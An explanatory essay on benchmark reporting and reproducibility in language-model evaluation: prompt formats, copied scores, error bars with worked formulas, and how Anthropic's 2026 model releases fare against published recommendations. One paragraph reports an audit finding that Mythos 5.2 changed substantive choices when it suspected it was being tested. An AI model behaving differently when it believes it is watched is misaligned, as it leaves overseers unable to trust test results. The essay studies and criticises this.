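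Open models also let researchers look for patterns across many developers' work. For *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), on which Sutawika was again third author, Emmy Liu, Amanda Bertsch and their colleagues gathered data on 92 open models. They predicted each model's benchmark scores from its size and the amount of training text, and found that adding other facts about its design and data improved the predictions by 3% to 28% in relative terms. The models differed in many ways at once, so this does not prove that any one choice caused better scores. But nobody outside the companies could have done the analysis if developers had not published details of how they built their models.

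Sutawika's own case for openness is broader than the joint one. On a personal web page, Sutawika says that "equitable and accessible language technologies" depend on "well governed open-source artifacts", and suggests supporting initiatives such as EleutherAI and AI2. This is a claim about who gets to use and build language technology, and the evidence on reproducibility does not establish it. An open model might work badly in Javanese even if outsiders can check all its scores, and a closed commercial model might serve Javanese speakers well.

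## Criticism of how labs report their results

In the 2024 tutorial, Sutawika and Schoelkopf showed the table of benchmark scores that Anthropic had published that year to announce its Claude 3 models. They placed two questions for the audience beside it: "Could you calculate these precise numbers yourself?" and "How fair are these comparisons?"

The first question would apply even if Anthropic had run every test carefully, because an outsider needs the full evaluation set-up to get the same figures. The second question concerns the rival models in such tables, whose scores may come from different set-ups. Sutawika and Schoelkopf did not answer either question on the slide or accuse Anthropic of a mistake. Later in the session, they said that many evaluators report little about their set-up and may even leave out the prompts. The Lessons paper, which they wrote with 28 others, has more specific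 cases.

### Formats that readers have to infer

Mistral AI reported an ARC-Challenge score for Mixtral-8x7B with 25 worked examples but did not describe the rest of its set-up. When Biderman and colleagues tried to reconstruct it, they got scores consistent with Mistral's from MMLU-style prompts but found no way to get them from standard cloze prompts. In their own experiment, Mixtral scored about 25 points higher with the MMLU-style format than with the cloze format, so a reader who guesses the wrong format could be badly misled. The May 2026 version of their paper uses the ARC scores of both Mistral's and Meta's Llama models as examples of the problem.

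This method can identify the format but perhaps not the worked examples, since two set-ups with different examples might both come close to the published number. It was also possible only because Mistral had released the weights. Sutawika and Schoelkopf used a table from the OLMES paper to show how common such guessing is. The table lists the formats behind published scores, and two of its thirteen labels have a question mark.

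Sutawika and Schoelkopf allow that people leave out key facts by accident, or because they don't realise the facts matter. But a developer can name the format in a few words, so leaving it out is hard to defend.

### Scores copied from rivals

When Meta introduced the first LLaMA models in 2023, it compared them with Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla. Neither model was available to outsiders, so Meta had to take the scores from their developers' papers. Biderman and colleagues call such figures "unverified". They advise against copying a score without confirming that exactly the same code produced it, and say that researchers who have no alternative should clearly mark the score as copied.

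Meta had no alternative, and leaving out PaLM and Chinchilla would have omitted two of the most relevant comparisons. The criticism therefore applies more to the companies that published scores for models nobody else could run. Biderman and colleagues also credit the first LLaMA paper with a relatively full account of its evaluation.

### Log-probabilities that outsiders cannot see

If a closed model's API does not return log-probabilities, outsiders cannot calculate the model's perplexity. They also cannot fairly compare its written answers with an open model's log-likelihood score, because these are different tests.

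This complaint is now much weaker when applied to comparisons of finished products. Hua and colleagues found that rankings were steadier when models wrote their answers, and current models often need to reason in writing before they answer. Evaluators can give open and closed models the same written test. The complaint still matters for research on base models, though Biderman and colleagues note that a growing number of companies no longer offer these, only chat products.

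### Missing error bars

Most papers on language models report no error bars "whatsoever", according to Sutawika and Schoelkopf, and the harder benchmarks are getting smaller. Both problems show up in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems from OpenAI. If a model solves a proportion *p* of *n* problems, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/164) ≈ 0.031

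A score of 80% therefore has a standard error of about 3.1 points and a 95% interval of roughly 74% to 86%. If a rival model scores 84%, the four-point gap could easily be luck unless a problem-by-problem comparison shows otherwise. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many problems.

Lm-eval's standard errors reflect only how much a score would change with a different set of questions. Biderman and colleagues point out that evaluators have to separately measure the effect of changing the prompt or retraining the model.

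Many evaluators instead run the same test several times and report the average or the spread. A model's answers can vary from run to run because software usually picks each token partly at random. Two invented models, both scoring 80% on HumanEval, show why repeated runs are no substitute for more questions. The consistent model solves the same 131 problems every time and always fails the other 33. Its score never changes between runs, but it might do several points better or worse on a new set of 164 problems. The erratic model has an 80% chance on every problem, so its score changes with each run. For an average over *K* runs:

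standard error = √((V + W/K)/n)

Here *V* is the variance in the model's chance of success from one problem to the next, and *W* is the average variance from its random choices on a single problem. At a score of 80%, *V* and *W* add up to 0.16, so after one run the standard error is 3.1 points for both models. After five runs it falls to 1.4 points for the erratic model, for which *V* is zero, but stays at 3.1 for the consistent model, for which *W* is zero. If a paper prints "± 1" without saying which variation it measured, readers cannot interpret the figure.

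Biderman and colleagues warn that error bars also cannot show when two scores come from different formats and should not be compared.

### From obstacles to incentives

The May 2024 version of the Lessons paper treats closed models mainly as an obstacle to research. The authors complain that comparisons with earlier work are "expensive (and sometimes impossible)" because companies withhold models, change them without notice or withdraw them. They say little about why a company might want its scores to be hard to check.

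In the May 2026 version, Biderman and colleagues add a motive, calling developers' evaluations "advertisements" and writing that developers "grade their own homework". This language is co-authored, and nothing as sharp appears in the tutorial, where Sutawika was one of only two speakers.

A company that sells a model also chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, so it has an incentive to mislead. That incentive does not prove that any company did, and some of what companies publish is unflattering. The charge of misleading reporting fits launch announcements better than system cards, which are long documents on a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in one set of security tests the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of any model the company evaluated. An advertisement would probably have left that out.

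Biderman and colleagues also praise the detail in OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper and welcome simple-evals, a small library in which OpenAI published evaluation code. Sutawika and Schoelkopf had recommended the library in the tutorial as a sign that shareable code "goes a long way".

### Reasons for withholding

The labs' critics acknowledge one defence for not publishing evaluation code. Biderman and colleagues recognise that labs run evaluations on internal infrastructure, and Sutawika and Schoelkopf mention that evaluation code may be entangled with the code that runs the model. That would make it hard for a company to publish one without the other. Simple-evals shows that a lab can write a separate version for outsiders, though this takes extra work and the result might not match the internal code exactly. Reliance on internal infrastructure doesn't justify withholding the prompts or the model's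 responses.

Cost is a better excuse for copying rivals' scores. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the cost of testing that model at $26.54 per task. The model wrote 275 million tokens, which would cost $11,000 at Anthropic's list price, excluding input tokens. A large lab can afford this for a few rivals, but a university group may not.

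Companies also have reason to keep some questions secret in private tests, to avoid contamination, but this would not justify withholding the sampling settings, the scaffold or the scoring rule.

Anthropic restricts access to a model for a further reason, the risk of misuse. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model, but says Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos only to organisations that apply for access. The risk of misuse is a serious reason, but the restriction leaves most outsiders unable to check any score that depends on Mythos.

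### Anthropic's 2026 releases

The joint paper's recommendations can serve as a checklist for more recent reports. Applying them to Anthropic's releases from June to November 2026 gives mixed results. Sutawika and the co-authors did not make this assessment.

Anthropic has disclosed some of its settings. Digital Applied (2026), a blog that reviewed the June system card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the coding scores were averages over five trials unless Anthropic noted otherwise. The model ran with default sampling and maximum effort, the setting that lets it reason longest. Those details would have answered part of the tutorial's first question. Averaging over five trials reduces the effect of the model's random choices but does not show how much the scores depend on the particular questions.

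The same card took competitors' scores from the competitors' own reports, as Digital Applied also notes. Anthropic disclosed this, as Biderman and colleagues ask. But unlike PaLM and Chinchilla, most rival models in 2026 are commercially available, so a developer could run them itself. One could argue that each company knows best how to get good results from its own model. The table would then compare every model at its best, in a set-up its developer chose, and readers should not treat a small gap as a difference between the models.

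Anthropic's reporting was better for at least one test in November. The announcement of Fable 5.2, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), includes results on RoboDojo, a public benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot. Anthropic compared Fable with other leading models "run on the same harness", meaning the same scaffold. Mowshowitz also points out that the older and cheaper Opus 5.5 still beat Fable 5.2 in a few of the official benchmark results.

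Anthropic has also corrected its mistakes in public. Two days after releasing its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company listed several changes in the card's changelog. The original text had given the wrong effort level for Fable's best result on the Vending-Bench benchmark and mislabeled the model in some figures. Anyone who tried to reproduce the Vending-Bench result from that text would have used the wrong effort level.

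Other readers have found larger gaps. In the first week of September, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Marie (2026) observed in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the published scores made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look like the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Fable 5.1. Marie did not believe the ranking and complained that such results often come with very little information about the scaffold, prompts, tools or sampling. Sutawika and Schoelkopf made a similar point in 2024, although the missing details now include the scaffold as well as the prompt.

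Safety results can have similar gaps. In an automated audit, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it was being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that confusing wording and incomplete results make it hard to tell how common this is. The system card also includes little about how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, so readers cannot judge how far good conduct in the tests predicts good conduct in use.

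The November announcement opens with achievements instead of scores. One, according to Anthropic, is that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Outsiders with the file can check a formal proof by computer, whatever prompt produced it. To judge how reliably the model does such work, they also need to know how many attempts failed and how much people helped.

### Outside testers and shared standards

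Independent firms now do much of the testing that developers' reports leave out, and several publish the uncertainty estimates that Sutawika and Schoelkopf found missing. On a leaderboard for building 3D scenes, Fable 5.2 had a rating of 1,271, with a 95% interval of 1,246 to 1,297 (EconoTimes, *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo*, 2026). The upper end of the runner-up's interval was 1,232, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

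Other rankings are less certain. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* also reports results on a second benchmark, APEX-Agents, on which Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6%, give or take 3.9 points, and Fable 5 scored 45.0%. If Fable's margin of error was about the same and the errors were independent, the 4.6-point gap has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so Fable's second place could be due to chance.

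Outside testers do not always make clear what their error bars measure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the effort level, token limit and sampling settings, and gives a margin of error for most scores. It reports one benchmark score as 63.33% ± 0.00. A margin that accounted for the choice of questions could not be zero at that score, so the ± 0.00 may mean that repeated runs all gave the same result, or that there was a single run with no estimate of error.

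Safeguards make outside testing harder still. Fable 5 passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so testers had to decide whether to count the older model's answers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how two firms handled this. Artificial Analysis found that the older model answered about 8% of the tasks in its index and counted those answers in Fable's score. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that treated every refusal as a failure. The blended score is more useful to customers, who will get the same mix of models, while the stricter score shows what Fable itself delivered. Nobody could independently evaluate Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it publicly.

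Some outsiders get access through the developer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, were consistent with the company's own view of how far the model could speed up AI research. The contents list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows that the card for the 5.2 models also has a section on METR's findings. Such testing is a useful check on a developer's judgement about risk, but it does not let anyone else reproduce the benchmark scores.

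Outside tests can also show whether high scores carry over to ordinary work. The research institute Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models, including the two at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard the institute expects of employees.

Biderman and colleagues were still calling for reporting standards in May 2026. Groups such as the EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers who study evaluation, can help draft common rules, but developers have to follow them. An outside tester can rerun a public benchmark and publish an error bar, but only the developer can disclose how many prompts it tried before choosing one, or which results it left out.
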